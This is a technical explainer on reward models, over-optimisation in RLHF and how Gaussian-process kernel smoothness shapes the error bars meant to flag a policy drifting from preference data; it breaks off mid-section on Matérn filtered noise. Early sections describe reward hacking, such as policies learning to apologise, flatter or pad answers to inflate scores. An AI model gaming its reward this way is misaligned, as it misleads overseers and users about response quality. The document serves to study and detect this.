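# Kernel smoothness and Gaussian-process uncertainty about reward models: does a smooth kernel make over-optimisation look safe?

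## Reward models, over-optimisation and Gaussian processes

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses to prompts. Developers train it on human judgements, then use its score as a proxy for those judgements when they train the language model. If this second stage of training goes far enough, the responses drift away from anything the human judges saw, and at some point the score keeps rising while the quality of the responses stalls or drops. A Gaussian process is a statistical model of an unknown function that gives each prediction an error bar, which widens as the input moves away from the data. The error bars of a Gaussian process over the reward should therefore, in principle, provide a warning of the drift. How early the warning comes depends on the kernel, which encodes an assumption about how smoothly the reward varies.

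### Training and using a reward model

Reward models are trained on comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma; GPT-4 answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The rater prefers GPT-4's answer. The dataset records the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$, without a numerical score for either response.

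To get from choices to numbers, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a latent reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between two rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training searches for the function $r$ that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The usual architecture is a pretrained language model whose output layer is replaced with one that produces a single number. The network turns the prompt and response into a feature vector $\phi(x,y)$, which has 4,096 components in LLaMA 7B, and the reward is a weighted sum of those components. If the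 network is frozen, fitting the weights in this sum is logistic regression on differences between feature vectors, but developers usually train the whole network.

The simplest way to use the finished reward model is best-of-n sampling: draw $n$ responses from a reference policy (a language model regarded as a probability distribution over responses) and keep the one with the highest score. Raising $n$ raises the expected score and moves the resulting distribution further from the reference. Researchers usually measure this shift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probability of a response, expressed in nats. For best-of-n, they long used the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper bound. For example,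 with two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. For long free-text answers, where the same response almost never comes up twice, the formula is close to exact.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy's own weights. The standard objective, which Liu and colleagues also give, is to maximise

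$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\tau$ sets the price of leaving the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The optimum has a closed form: each response gets its reference probability times $e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$, rescaled so that the total is one. Nothing in that expression refers to the preference data. Two responses with equal reference probability and equal score end up equally likely, even if the reward model has seen thousands of comparisons near one of them and none near the other.

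### Over-optimisation

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a small, typical case in which a reward model had learned to give apologies high scores. Reinforcement learning then pushed the policy towards apologising, the scores inflated, and the training run collapsed.

The reference measurement of the effect is older. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked with models of the GPT-3 generation and got round the cost of human labels by replacing the humans. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and the authors trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and watched the gold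 score. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the initial policy, and the gold score set to zero at the start, two curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ measures the early gain and $\beta$ measures how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e \approx 2.7$ times that distance, so its decline is gentler. The authors doubt that the second formula holds near the origin, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the gold scores up to $n = 60{,}000$, about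 10 nats. OpenAI reports that under reinforcement learning, in settings such as summarisation, the true objective typically began to fall at around 10 nats.

Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. The KL penalty had no advantage over stopping the run early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings. They also warn against using KL to compare different optimisers, since a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL, and a large change can leave the reward unaffected.

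The pattern also appears in newer models than those that first showed it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes, and reports that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows it, though each round helps less than the last.

Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, covers several mechanisms, and only some of them make the gold score fall rather than flatten. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for high noise, an effect known as regressional Goodhart. If reward and noise are Gaussian with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true reward on average. The true reward still rises in this case, so a fall must have another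 cause.

Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to be the main cause. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define this as selection that pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. They explain that the learned relationship may have been an approximation that was accurate only near the data, like a straight line fitted to a gentle curve, or the relationship itself may change, as when wind speed exceeds what the instrument can measure. Answer length is a standard example for reward models. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model extrapolates that longer is always better, and the policy learns to write answers that are longer than readers want.

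An error bar should detect extremal Goodhart, because that failure happens away from the data and an error bar can widen with distance from the data. It cannot detect other failures. For example, raters sometimes choose an answer that only looks right, and more labels of that kind would narrow the error bar around the wrong value. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up leaves out this source of over-optimisation.

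### A prediction with an error bar

*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, begins by pointing out that most reward models return a single score and leave out the uncertainty that comes from limited feedback. Gaussian processes are one way to estimate that uncertainty, and the one whose behaviour is easiest to analyse mathematically.

Write $z$ for a prompt together with a response, or for the feature vector of the two. A Gaussian process treats the reward function $r$ as random. It assigns a random variable $r(z)$ to every input, in such a way that any finite handful of these variables follows a joint Gaussian distribution. Two ingredients specify it completely. The prior mean $m(z)$ is the prediction before any data, and most users set it to zero. The kernel $k(z,z')$ is the covariance between the reward at $z$ and the reward at $z'$. Rasmussen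 and Williams (2006), in *Regression*, a chapter of their standard textbook, use the squared-exponential kernel as their running example:

$$k(z,z') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{|z-z'|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The constant $\sigma_f$ is the prior standard deviation, which is the size of the error bar before there is any data. The length-scale $\ell$ is roughly how far one has to move before the reward can change appreciably. Inputs several length-scales apart have nearly independent rewards.

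Suppose for the moment that raters give numbers rather than choices, so that the data are scores $t_i = r(z_i) + \varepsilon_i$, where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and Gaussian with variance $\sigma_n^2$. The observed scores and the unknown reward $r(z_*)$ at a new input are then jointly Gaussian, and the textbook rule for conditioning one part of a Gaussian vector on another gives the posterior directly. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of data points, $\mathbf{k}_*$ the vector of kernel values between the new input and each data point, and $\mathbf{t}$ and $\mathbf{m}$ the vectors of observed scores and of prior means. Then

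$$\mu(z_*) = m(z_*) + \mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}(\mathbf{t} - \mathbf{m}),$$

$$s^2(z_*) = k(z_*,z_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*.$$

The posterior mean $\mu$ is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the differences between the observed values and their prior means. The posterior variance $s^2$ is the prior variance minus a term for how much the data reduce uncertainty about this input, and its square root is the error bar. Far from all the data, the squared-exponential kernel makes every entry of $\mathbf{k}_*$ nearly zero, so the subtracted term is also nearly zero and the error bar is close to $\sigma_f$.

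With a single observation, the posterior standard deviation simplifies to $\sigma_f\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the observation and the reward in question (Garnett, 2023, *Gaussian Processes*, a chapter of a textbook on Bayesian optimisation). If $\sigma_f = 1$ and the observation is noiseless, the standard deviation is 0.47 half a length-scale away, 0.80 at one length-scale, and 0.99 at two, where the observation barely reduces the uncertainty.

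The observed scores $\mathbf{t}$ appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. If the kernel and noise level are fixed and the observations are Gaussian, the error bar therefore depends on where the data lie, not on the scores raters gave. Whether raters loved or hated every long answer in the dataset, the error bar on a still longer answer is the same. Contradictory scores would not widen it either. A wide error bar indicates poor data coverage, as judged by the kernel's assumptions about distance and smoothness, and is not evidence that the reward has begun to go wrong.

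In practice, people estimate the length-scale and the noise from the scores, so the scores can influence the error bar through these estimates. Rasmussen and Williams generated points from a process with $\ell = 1$ and $\sigma_n = 0.1$, then fitted the same points with the wrong length-scale and let the other parameters adjust. With $\ell = 0.3$, the estimated noise fell to 0.00005, and the fitted function wiggled through every point, with error bars that widened quickly between points. With $\ell = 3$, the estimated noise rose to 0.89, and the fitted function became a slowly varying curve, with the remaining variation attributed to noise. The marginal likelihood, the usual criterion for choosing these parameters, clearly favoured the correct values, though the problem had one input dimension, not 4,096.

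In that example, one kind of uncertainty also replaces another. Epistemic uncertainty, $s^2$ in the formulas, comes from a lack of data and shrinks with more observations nearby. Noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is $\sigma_n^2$. It comes from raters who disagree with each other or with themselves, and no amount of data removes it. Some reward models with error bars estimate only the noise. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response its own mean and standard deviation to capture how much human preferences vary from case to case. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) puts the two kinds in separate parts of one model. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that matters for detecting a policy that has moved away from the training data, because the noise may well be low even for a strange response that no rater has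 seen yet.

### Learning from comparisons

Real preference data contain choices and no scores, so the formulas above need an adaptation. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, supplied the one that people still use; Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LILO*, call it a standard model and fit it to comparisons that a language model labels. It places a Gaussian process over a latent utility, here the reward $r$, and supposes that a rater perceives each response's utility with a little Gaussian error and picks whichever seems larger. The probability that the rater prefers $v$ to $u$ is then

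$$P(v \succ u) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r(v)-r(u)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian and $\sigma$ the size of the perceptual error. This "probit" likelihood is a close cousin of Bradley-Terry, with a Gaussian curve in place of the logistic one.

The drawback is that the posterior is no longer Gaussian. *DT-PBO* (2025) describes it as a skewed Gaussian process, intractable to compute with directly. Chu and Ghahramani replace it with a Gaussian using the Laplace approximation. They first find the most probable vector of rewards for the responses in the data, which is a convex problem, so any local optimum is global. They then measure the curvature of the log-posterior at that point and use the Gaussian centred there with the same curvature. The approximate posterior covariance is $(K^{-1}+\Lambda)^{-1}$, where $K$ is again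 the kernel matrix and $\Lambda$ is the curvature that the comparisons contribute.

The error bars are now only approximately independent of the observed values, because $\Lambda$ depends on the fitted rewards. A comparison between two responses with equal fitted rewards contributes a curvature of about $0.64/(2\sigma^2)$. If the winner's fitted reward is higher by $2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, the contribution falls to about $0.11/(2\sigma^2)$, because a predictable result adds little information. This dependence changes only how much each comparison counts. Far from all the comparisons, the kernel still determines the error bars.

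A deeper change is in what the error bar measures. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves each probability above unchanged, because the constant cancels in the difference. The Bradley-Terry model has the same property, and Liu and colleagues conclude that only differences in reward are identifiable from pairwise data. Since raters compare responses to the same prompt, one could even add a different constant for each prompt without changing the probabilities. In the Laplace approximation, $\Lambda$ is exactly zero in the direction that shifts all the rewards together, so only the prior constrains their overall level.

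If two responses have independent rewards under the prior, each with variance 1, repeated comparisons between them shrink the variance of the difference in their rewards from 2 towards zero but leave the variance of the sum at 2. Each response's own variance therefore never drops below 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.71, however many comparisons raters make. Anyone who used these individual variances as a warning sign would flag both responses as risky even if they were the most compared pair in the dataset.

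The well-defined quantity is the variance of a difference,

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[r(z)-r(z')\big] = s^2(z) + s^2(z') - 2\,c(z,z'),$$

where $c$ is the posterior covariance between the two rewards. It is the same expression that Chu and Ghahramani use to predict a new comparison, minus their $2\sigma^2$ for the rater's own noise. To speak of "the" error bar on a response one has to fix a comparison point, and a typical response from the reference policy is the natural choice. (Gao and colleagues did something similar when they shifted every reward model so that the initial policy scored zero on average.) The choice matters for a drifting policy. Two strange responses that lie close together have highly correlated rewards, so the difference between them can carry a small error bar even when both are far from anything a rater has seen. Measured against the reference policy, the same two responses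 carry a large one.

As an optimiser moves a policy step by step beyond the preference data, the reward model's score keeps rising, while the true reward rises for a while and then falls. Over the same distance, the error bar on the policy's advantage over the reference policy starts small and widens towards its prior size. The kernel determines how quickly it widens. Commonly used kernels range from very rough to perfectly smooth, and most belong to the Matérn family. A more cautious method is to maximise the lower confidence bound, which is the predicted reward minus a multiple of the error bar, instead of the raw score. This protects the true reward only if the error bar widens soon enough, so the question is whether it grows before the true reward falls or whether a smooth kernel keeps it narrow until the policy is past the peak.

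## What the smoothness of a kernel assumes

*Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) starts from the assumption, shared by all the usual kernels, that nearby inputs have similar values. The kernels differ in how smoothly they assume the reward changes from one input to the next, and the smoothest assumes much more than its simple formula suggests.

### The Matérn family

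A kernel is stationary if it depends only on the difference $z-z'$ between two inputs. Under a stationary kernel, every response has the same prior variance, and two bizarre responses have the same correlation as two ordinary responses separated by the same step. A kernel is isotropic if it depends only on the distance $h=|z-z'|$ and not the direction. Stationarity is attractive because the model returns to its prior in regions without data. Meronen, Irwanto and Solin (2020), in *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning*, designed activation functions for neural networks to imitate that behaviour.

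The Matérn kernels are isotropic, and they have the form

$$k(z,z') = \sigma_f^2\,\frac{2^{1-\nu}}{\Gamma(\nu)}\left(\frac{\sqrt{2\nu}\,h}{\ell}\right)^{\nu} K_\nu\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2\nu}\,h}{\ell}\right),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, $K_\nu$ is the modified Bessel function of the second kind, and $\nu > 0$ is the smoothness parameter. When $\nu$ is a half-integer, the Bessel function reduces to an exponential times a polynomial. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, list the three cases in wide use:

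$$\nu = \tfrac12: \quad k = \sigma_f^2\, e^{-h/\ell},$$

$$\nu = \tfrac32: \quad k = \sigma_f^2\left(1+\frac{\sqrt3\,h}{\ell}\right)e^{-\sqrt3\,h/\ell},$$

$$\nu = \tfrac52: \quad k = \sigma_f^2\left(1+\frac{\sqrt5\,h}{\ell}+\frac{5h^2}{3\ell^2}\right)e^{-\sqrt5\,h/\ell}.$$

With $\nu=1/2$, the formula gives the exponential kernel. As $\nu$ goes to infinity, it converges to the squared-exponential kernel, $\sigma_f^2\exp(-h^2/2\ell^2)$. As $\nu$ falls to zero, it approaches the kernel of independent noise at every input, and *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) includes this limit in the family.

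The factor $\sqrt{2\nu}$ is a convention. *Matern Correlation* (2024) traces the family's name to a 1999 book by the statistician Michael Stein, and the form now standard in machine learning to Rasmussen and Williams. Without the factor, raising $\nu$ would also stretch the kernel, and the correlation at one length-scale would double from 0.37 to 0.74 between $\nu=1/2$ and $\nu=3/2$. With it, the correlations stay comparable:

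| Distance | $\nu=1/2$ | $\nu=3/2$ | $\nu=5/2$ | Squared-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1\,\ell$ | 0.905 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| $\ell$ | 0.368 | 0.483 | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| $3\,\ell$ | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.011 |

At a distance of three length-scales the order has reversed, and the squared-exponential kernel has the lowest correlation of the four. A smooth kernel therefore does not necessarily correlate points over long distances. The most important difference between the kernels is at very short distances.

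### Smoothness, length-scale and prior variance

The three parameters are easy to confuse because each can make a plotted function look more or less erratic. Their effects are easiest to tell apart in a sample function, which is a single function drawn at random from the prior.

Doubling $\sigma_f$ stretches the graph of a sample function vertically by a factor of two, and doubling $\ell$ stretches it horizontally by the same factor. Either change is equivalent to relabelling an axis. Changing $\nu$ alters how smooth the function is at small scales, which relabelling the axes cannot undo.

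The expected squared change in the reward between two inputs is $2(\sigma_f^2 - k(z,z'))$. With $\sigma_f=1$ and two inputs a hundredth of a length-scale apart, the typical (root-mean-square) change is 0.14 under the exponential kernel, 0.017 under $\nu=3/2$ and 0.010 under the squared-exponential. If the inputs are a hundred times closer, the squared-exponential change is also a hundred times smaller. The typical slope between the two points therefore stays at about 1 per length-scale, and a magnified sample looks like a straight line. The exponential change is only ten times smaller, so the slope rises from 14 to 141. It keeps rising as the points approach each other, so a sample from the exponential kernel is jagged at every scale and has no derivative.

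In general, $\nu$ determines how many times samples from a Matérn process can be differentiated. They are $m$ times differentiable in the mean-square sense only if $m<\nu$, as *Shared-Endpoint Correlations and Hierarchy in Random Flows on Graphs* (2024) restates. *Sample Path Regularity of Gaussian Processes from the Covariance Kernel* (2023) proves that, when $\nu$ is not an integer, individual sample functions have exactly $\lfloor\nu\rfloor$ continuous derivatives: none for $\nu=1/2$, one for $\nu=3/2$ and two for $\nu=5/2$.

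For a reward model, the smoothness parameter controls whether the reward can turn sharply between two almost identical responses. Shortening the length-scale $\ell$ makes a squared-exponential sample wiggle more, but the sample is still perfectly smooth.

### Frequencies and analytic functions

Another way to describe a stationary kernel is to break its sample functions into waves. The spectral density $S(\omega)$, the Fourier transform of the kernel, gives the share of the prior variance at each frequency $\omega$. With $p$ input dimensions, the Matérn and squared-exponential densities are

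$$S_\nu(\omega) \propto \left(\frac{2\nu}{\ell^2}+|\omega|^2\right)^{-(\nu+p/2)}, \qquad S_{\mathrm{SE}}(\omega) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\ell^2|\omega|^2}{2}\right).$$

The Matérn density has a power-law tail. In one dimension, the exponential kernel's density is a Cauchy distribution. *Sequential Inference for Gaussian Processes* (Waxman, Llorente and Djurić, 2026) contrasts this with the lighter Gaussian tail of the squared-exponential kernel. At the frequency $\omega = 10/\ell$, the Matérn density relative to its value at zero is about 1 in 100 for $\nu=1/2$, 1 in 1,200 for $\nu=3/2$ and 1 in 9,000 for $\nu=5/2$. For the squared-exponential kernel, it is about 2 in $10^{22}$.

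The tail of $S(\omega)$ determines how many derivatives exist. Differentiating a wave of frequency $\omega$ multiplies its amplitude by $\omega$ and its variance by $\omega^2$, so in one dimension the $m$-th derivative has variance proportional to $\int \omega^{2m}S(\omega)\,d\omega$. For a Matérn kernel the integrand behaves like $\omega^{2m-2\nu-1}$ at high frequencies, so the integral is finite only if $m<\nu$, the same condition as before. For the squared-exponential kernel the integral is finite for every $m$, so all derivatives exist.

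The squared-exponential kernel goes further. Its functions are analytic, which means that the Taylor series around any point converges to the function near that point. For this kernel, the series converges to the function everywhere. An analytic function's values in a small neighbourhood determine it everywhere, because they determine all its derivatives at one point, and those derivatives determine the series.

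A function's values on one interval determine it everywhere if it is analytic, but not if it is merely infinitely differentiable. For example, the function that equals $\exp(-1/(1-x^2))$ between $-1$ and $1$ and zero elsewhere has derivatives of every order, but someone who saw only its values beyond $x=1$ would see only zeros and could not infer the bump. Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, therefore distinguish kernels by whether their functions are analytic. For stationary kernels, they explain, analyticity essentially corresponds to a spectral density that decays at least exponentially. They also describe kernels with slower decay whose functions are infinitely differentiable but not analytic, and these behave more like Matérn kernels.

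Suppose a single number $x$ measured how flattering a response is, and the reward were an analytic function of $x$. Exact knowledge of the reward over a narrow range of mild flattery would then determine the reward for even the most extreme flattery, without any rater seeing an extreme example. Real data are finite and noisy, so a Gaussian process never becomes completely certain about extreme flattery, but with a squared-exponential kernel its error bars there shrink towards zero as data from the mild range accumulate.

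### The error bar as a worst case

The error bar also has a meaning that involves no probability. Each kernel comes with its own collection of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and a norm that measures how complicated each function is. The building blocks are copies of the kernel centred at different inputs. A weighted sum $f(z)=\sum_i c_i\,k(z,a_i)$ has squared norm

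$$\|f\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\, k(a_i,a_j),$$

and the RKHS consists of all such sums together with their limits in this norm. The inner product that goes with the norm has a convenient property: the value of $f$ at any input is its inner product with the kernel centred there, $f(z)=\langle f, k(\cdot,z)\rangle$.

For a stationary kernel, the norm has an equivalent form in terms of frequencies,

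$$\|f\|^2 \propto \int \frac{|\hat f(\omega)|^2}{S(\omega)}\,d\omega,$$

where $\hat f$ is the Fourier transform of $f$. Dividing by $S(\omega)$ makes a frequency expensive if the kernel gives it little variance. A function with too much content at such frequencies has infinite norm and lies outside the space.

Now suppose that the observed rewards are exact and the prior mean is zero. The posterior mean at a new input $z_*$ is then a weighted sum of the observed rewards, $\mu(z_*)=\sum_i w_i\, r(z_i)$, with weights $\mathbf{w}=K^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*$. If the true reward $r$ belongs to the RKHS, the prediction error is also an inner product:

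$$r(z_*)-\mu(z_*) = \langle r, e\rangle, \qquad e = k(\cdot,z_*)-\sum_i w_i\,k(\cdot,z_i).$$

The size of an inner product never exceeds the product of the two norms. Expanding the norm of $e$ gives

$$\|e\|^2 = k(z_*,z_*)-2\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{k}_*+\mathbf{w}^{\top}K\mathbf{w} = k(z_*,z_*)-\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{k}_* = s^2(z_*),$$

which is the posterior variance without noise. Therefore

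$$|r(z_*)-\mu(z_*)| \le \|r\|\, s(z_*).$$

The two sides are equal when $r$ is a multiple of $e$. So the posterior standard deviation at $z_*$ equals the largest interpolation error at $z_*$ among all functions with norm at most 1. Kanagawa and colleagues prove this identity.

The worst function, $e$, is zero at every data point, so it fits a flat set of observations perfectly. For a reward model, the error bar therefore measures how deep a dip of norm 1 could be at $z_*$ without changing the reward at any data point.

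The same argument applies to the difference in reward between $z_*$ and a reference response $z_0$, with $k(\cdot,z_*)-k(\cdot,z_0)$ replacing $k(\cdot,z_*)$ and exact differences replacing exact scores. Karvonen and Oates show that, when observations are noisy, the posterior variance is the minimum over the weights $w_i$ of the squared worst-case error plus $\sigma_n^2\sum_i w_i^2$, which penalises large weights on noisy observations.

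A smoother kernel narrows the error bar because it allows fewer functions, which leaves less room for a dip between or beyond the observations. For a fixed length-scale, every function with finite norm under $\nu=5/2$ also has finite norm under $\nu=3/2$, but not the reverse, and the squared-exponential space lies inside all the Matérn spaces.

The rule has exceptions when data are very scarce, because the smooth kernel's advantage comes from combining many observations. Kernels with the same $\sigma_f$ have the same total variance, so a smooth kernel puts more of it at low frequencies and assigns a lower norm to some slowly varying functions. With a single exact observation three length-scales away, the squared-exponential error bar is slightly wider than the exponential one, at 0.9999 against 0.9988.

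### A reward that drops once raters notice flattery

The bound is only useful if the true reward has a finite norm. Suppose again that $x$ measures flattery, with everything else about the response fixed, and that raters mark a response down once $x$ passes the threshold at which they notice the flattery. The drop could take several shapes. The reward could jump down at the threshold, or it could stay constant until the threshold and then decline linearly, which gives it a kink. It could also start to decline gradually, so that the slope is continuous but the curvature jumps, or follow a logistic curve, which is smooth everywhere.

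In one dimension, a function with a jump has a Fourier transform that decays like $1/\omega$. For a kink the decay is $1/\omega^2$, and for a jump in curvature it is $1/\omega^3$. Putting these into the frequency form of the norm shows which kernels keep it finite over a bounded range of $x$:

| Shape of the drop | $\nu=1/2$ | $\nu=3/2$ | $\nu=5/2$ | Squared-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |
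| Kink | finite | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Jump in curvature | finite | finite | infinite | infinite |
| Logistic curve | finite | finite | finite | infinite |

The last row is perhaps the most surprising. A logistic curve has derivatives of every order and is even analytic on the real line, but its squared-exponential norm is infinite because its high-frequency content decays only exponentially, and a finite norm requires something close to Gaussian decay. A dip with a Gaussian profile has a finite norm only if its standard deviation is above $\ell/\sqrt2$, about 0.71 length-scales.

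No Matérn kernel gives a finite norm to a true jump, though a steep slope can come arbitrarily close to one. For the exponential kernel in one dimension the norm has a simple form,

$$\|f\|^2 = \frac{1}{2\sigma_f^2}\int\left(\frac{f(x)^2}{\ell}+\ell\, f'(x)^2\right)dx.$$

If the reward falls by $\sigma_f$ in a straight line over a hundredth of a length-scale, the slope term alone adds 50 to the squared norm, so the norm is at least 7. The bound then allows an error of at least seven error bars. If the same fall happens over a ten-thousandth of a length-scale, the bound allows an error of at least 70 error bars, even though the error bars are the same size in both cases.

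The posterior mean can still fit well when the norm is infinite. Karvonen and Oates point out that all the usual stationary kernels are universal, meaning that on a bounded region, functions from the RKHS can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. But the error no longer has a guaranteed limit, because the bound is the norm times the error bar, and an infinite norm makes that bound infinite.

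More input dimensions make the condition harder to meet. Kanagawa and colleagues describe the Matérn RKHS as a Sobolev space of order $\nu+p/2$, which roughly means that its functions need $\nu+p/2$ square-integrable derivatives. When $p=1$, the exponential kernel requires one derivative, which a function with a kink has. When $p=2$, it requires one and a half, and a reward with a kink along a line does not meet the condition. In a feature space with 4,096 dimensions, like that of LLaMA 7B, even this kernel, the roughest of the common ones, requires 2,048.5. If the features lie on a smooth surface of fewer dimensions, $p$ is the surface's dimension instead.

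### Sample functions and functions of finite norm

That last result is consistent with exponential samples being jagged at every scale, because a sample function lies outside the RKHS of its own kernel. This holds with probability one whenever the RKHS has infinitely many dimensions, as it does for all the kernels here.

Kanagawa and colleagues explain informally why Gaussian-process samples fall outside the kernel's RKHS. We can write a sample as a sum of basis functions, each with RKHS norm 1 and multiplied by an independent standard Gaussian number. The expected squared norm of the first $m$ terms is $m$, which grows without limit as $m$ increases. They caution that this is not a proof, since the sum does not converge in the RKHS norm, but the conclusion is a theorem.

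Members of the RKHS are smoother than samples by about $p/2$ derivatives. Under the exponential kernel in one dimension, samples are nowhere differentiable, while members of the RKHS have a square-integrable derivative. The posterior mean looks smoother than the samples because it is a finite sum of kernels and so belongs to the RKHS. The difference is slight for the squared-exponential kernel because its samples are also infinitely differentiable, though they still fall outside the RKHS.

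There are therefore two ways to justify the same error bar. The first takes the prior literally and treats the true reward as a typical sample from it. The reward then lies within 1.96 posterior standard deviations of the prediction with 95% probability, averaged over rewards drawn from the prior. The second is a worst-case reading, which assumes that the norm of the reward is at most some number $B$. Every reward that meets this condition lies within $B$ posterior standard deviations of the prediction at every input at once.

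Under the exponential kernel, the two readings give different results for a reward with a kink. With two or more input dimensions, the reward has infinite norm, so the worst-case bound does not apply to it. But it is much smoother than a typical sample from that kernel, so it is not too rough for the prior. Under the squared-exponential kernel, the norm is also infinite, and the reward is too rough for the prior because samples from that kernel have no kinks.

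### Stein's case for Matérn kernels

In the best-known objection to the squared-exponential kernel, Stein's 1999 book *Interpolation of Spatial Data* argued that such strong smoothness is unrealistic for many physical processes and recommended the Matérn family instead. One reason given is that, under the squared-exponential kernel, observing a process over any interval before time zero, however short, would allow perfect prediction at all later times. Karvonen and Oates review the argument and think it need not persuade everyone, because some of Stein's evidence is empirical and Stein concedes that the setting of the perfect-prediction result rarely occurs in practice. Karvonen and Oates add theorems for finite data sets, which show how small the variance becomes even far from the observations.

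They still consider Stein's advice sensible, and suggest a Matérn kernel with $\nu=3/2$ or $\nu=5/2$ as a default when there is no real prior information. But popular packages such as GPy and scikit-learn default to the squared-exponential kernel. Karvonen and Oates attribute that kernel's popularity partly to its simple formula and partly to its lack of the parameter $\nu$, which is hard to estimate from finite data.

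Numerical instability is another warning sign. With $\ell=2$ and exact observations at only eight evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, the squared-exponential kernel matrix is so close to singular that double-precision arithmetic cannot invert it reliably. Software usually handles this by adding a little artificial noise, which changes the model.

A smoother kernel lets a Gaussian process learn the reward from less data, provided the reward is as smooth as the kernel assumes. Kanagawa and colleagues show that with exact observations on a regular grid of $n$ points, a Matérn error bar shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\nu/p}$. In one dimension, a hundred times as much data makes the error bar 10 times smaller for $\nu=1/2$ and 100,000 times smaller for $\nu=5/2$. If the reward is that smooth, a rough kernel makes the error bars much too wide, so a pessimistic optimiser rejects good responses.

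Stein had physical processes in mind, and the case for extreme smoothness looks even weaker for human preferences. One wrong digit can make a correct calculation worthless, and a rater may stop trusting a response at the first invented citation. The closer together the feature vectors of the responses with and without the error, the more abrupt such a change is as a function of the model's inputs.

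The main argument for the squared-exponential kernel is that preference data are noisy. Karvonen and Oates say the kernel can fail catastrophically with exact observations, but they consider it far less dangerous with noisy ones. They would still not choose it on purpose.

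## How fast uncertainty grows away from the data

Suppose again that one number $x$ measures how flattering a response is, and that raters have scored every degree of flattery up to $x=0$ without error. Optimisation then pushes the policy to $x=h$, a distance $h$ beyond the most flattering rated response. For a Matérn kernel, the width of the error bar there has an exact formula. It follows from two known results: a Matérn process is filtered white noise, and the data leave only the noise between $0$ and $h$ undetermined.

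### Filtered noise

White noise is a stream of independent random shocks, one at every point of the line. Meronen and colleagues factorise the Matérn spectral density and find that the reward at $x$ is a weighted sum of all the shocks up to $x$,

$$r(x)=\int_0^\infty g(u)\,dW(x-u), \qquad g(u)\propto u^{\nu-1/2}e^{-\lambda u}, \qquad \lambda=\frac{\sqrt{2\nu}}{\ell}.$$

The function $g$ is the filter's response, the effect a shock still has at a distance $u$ further on. *Fractional Brownian motion, the Matern process, and stochastic modeling of turbulent dispersion* (2016) interprets the same construction physically as a damped oscillator driven by white noise.

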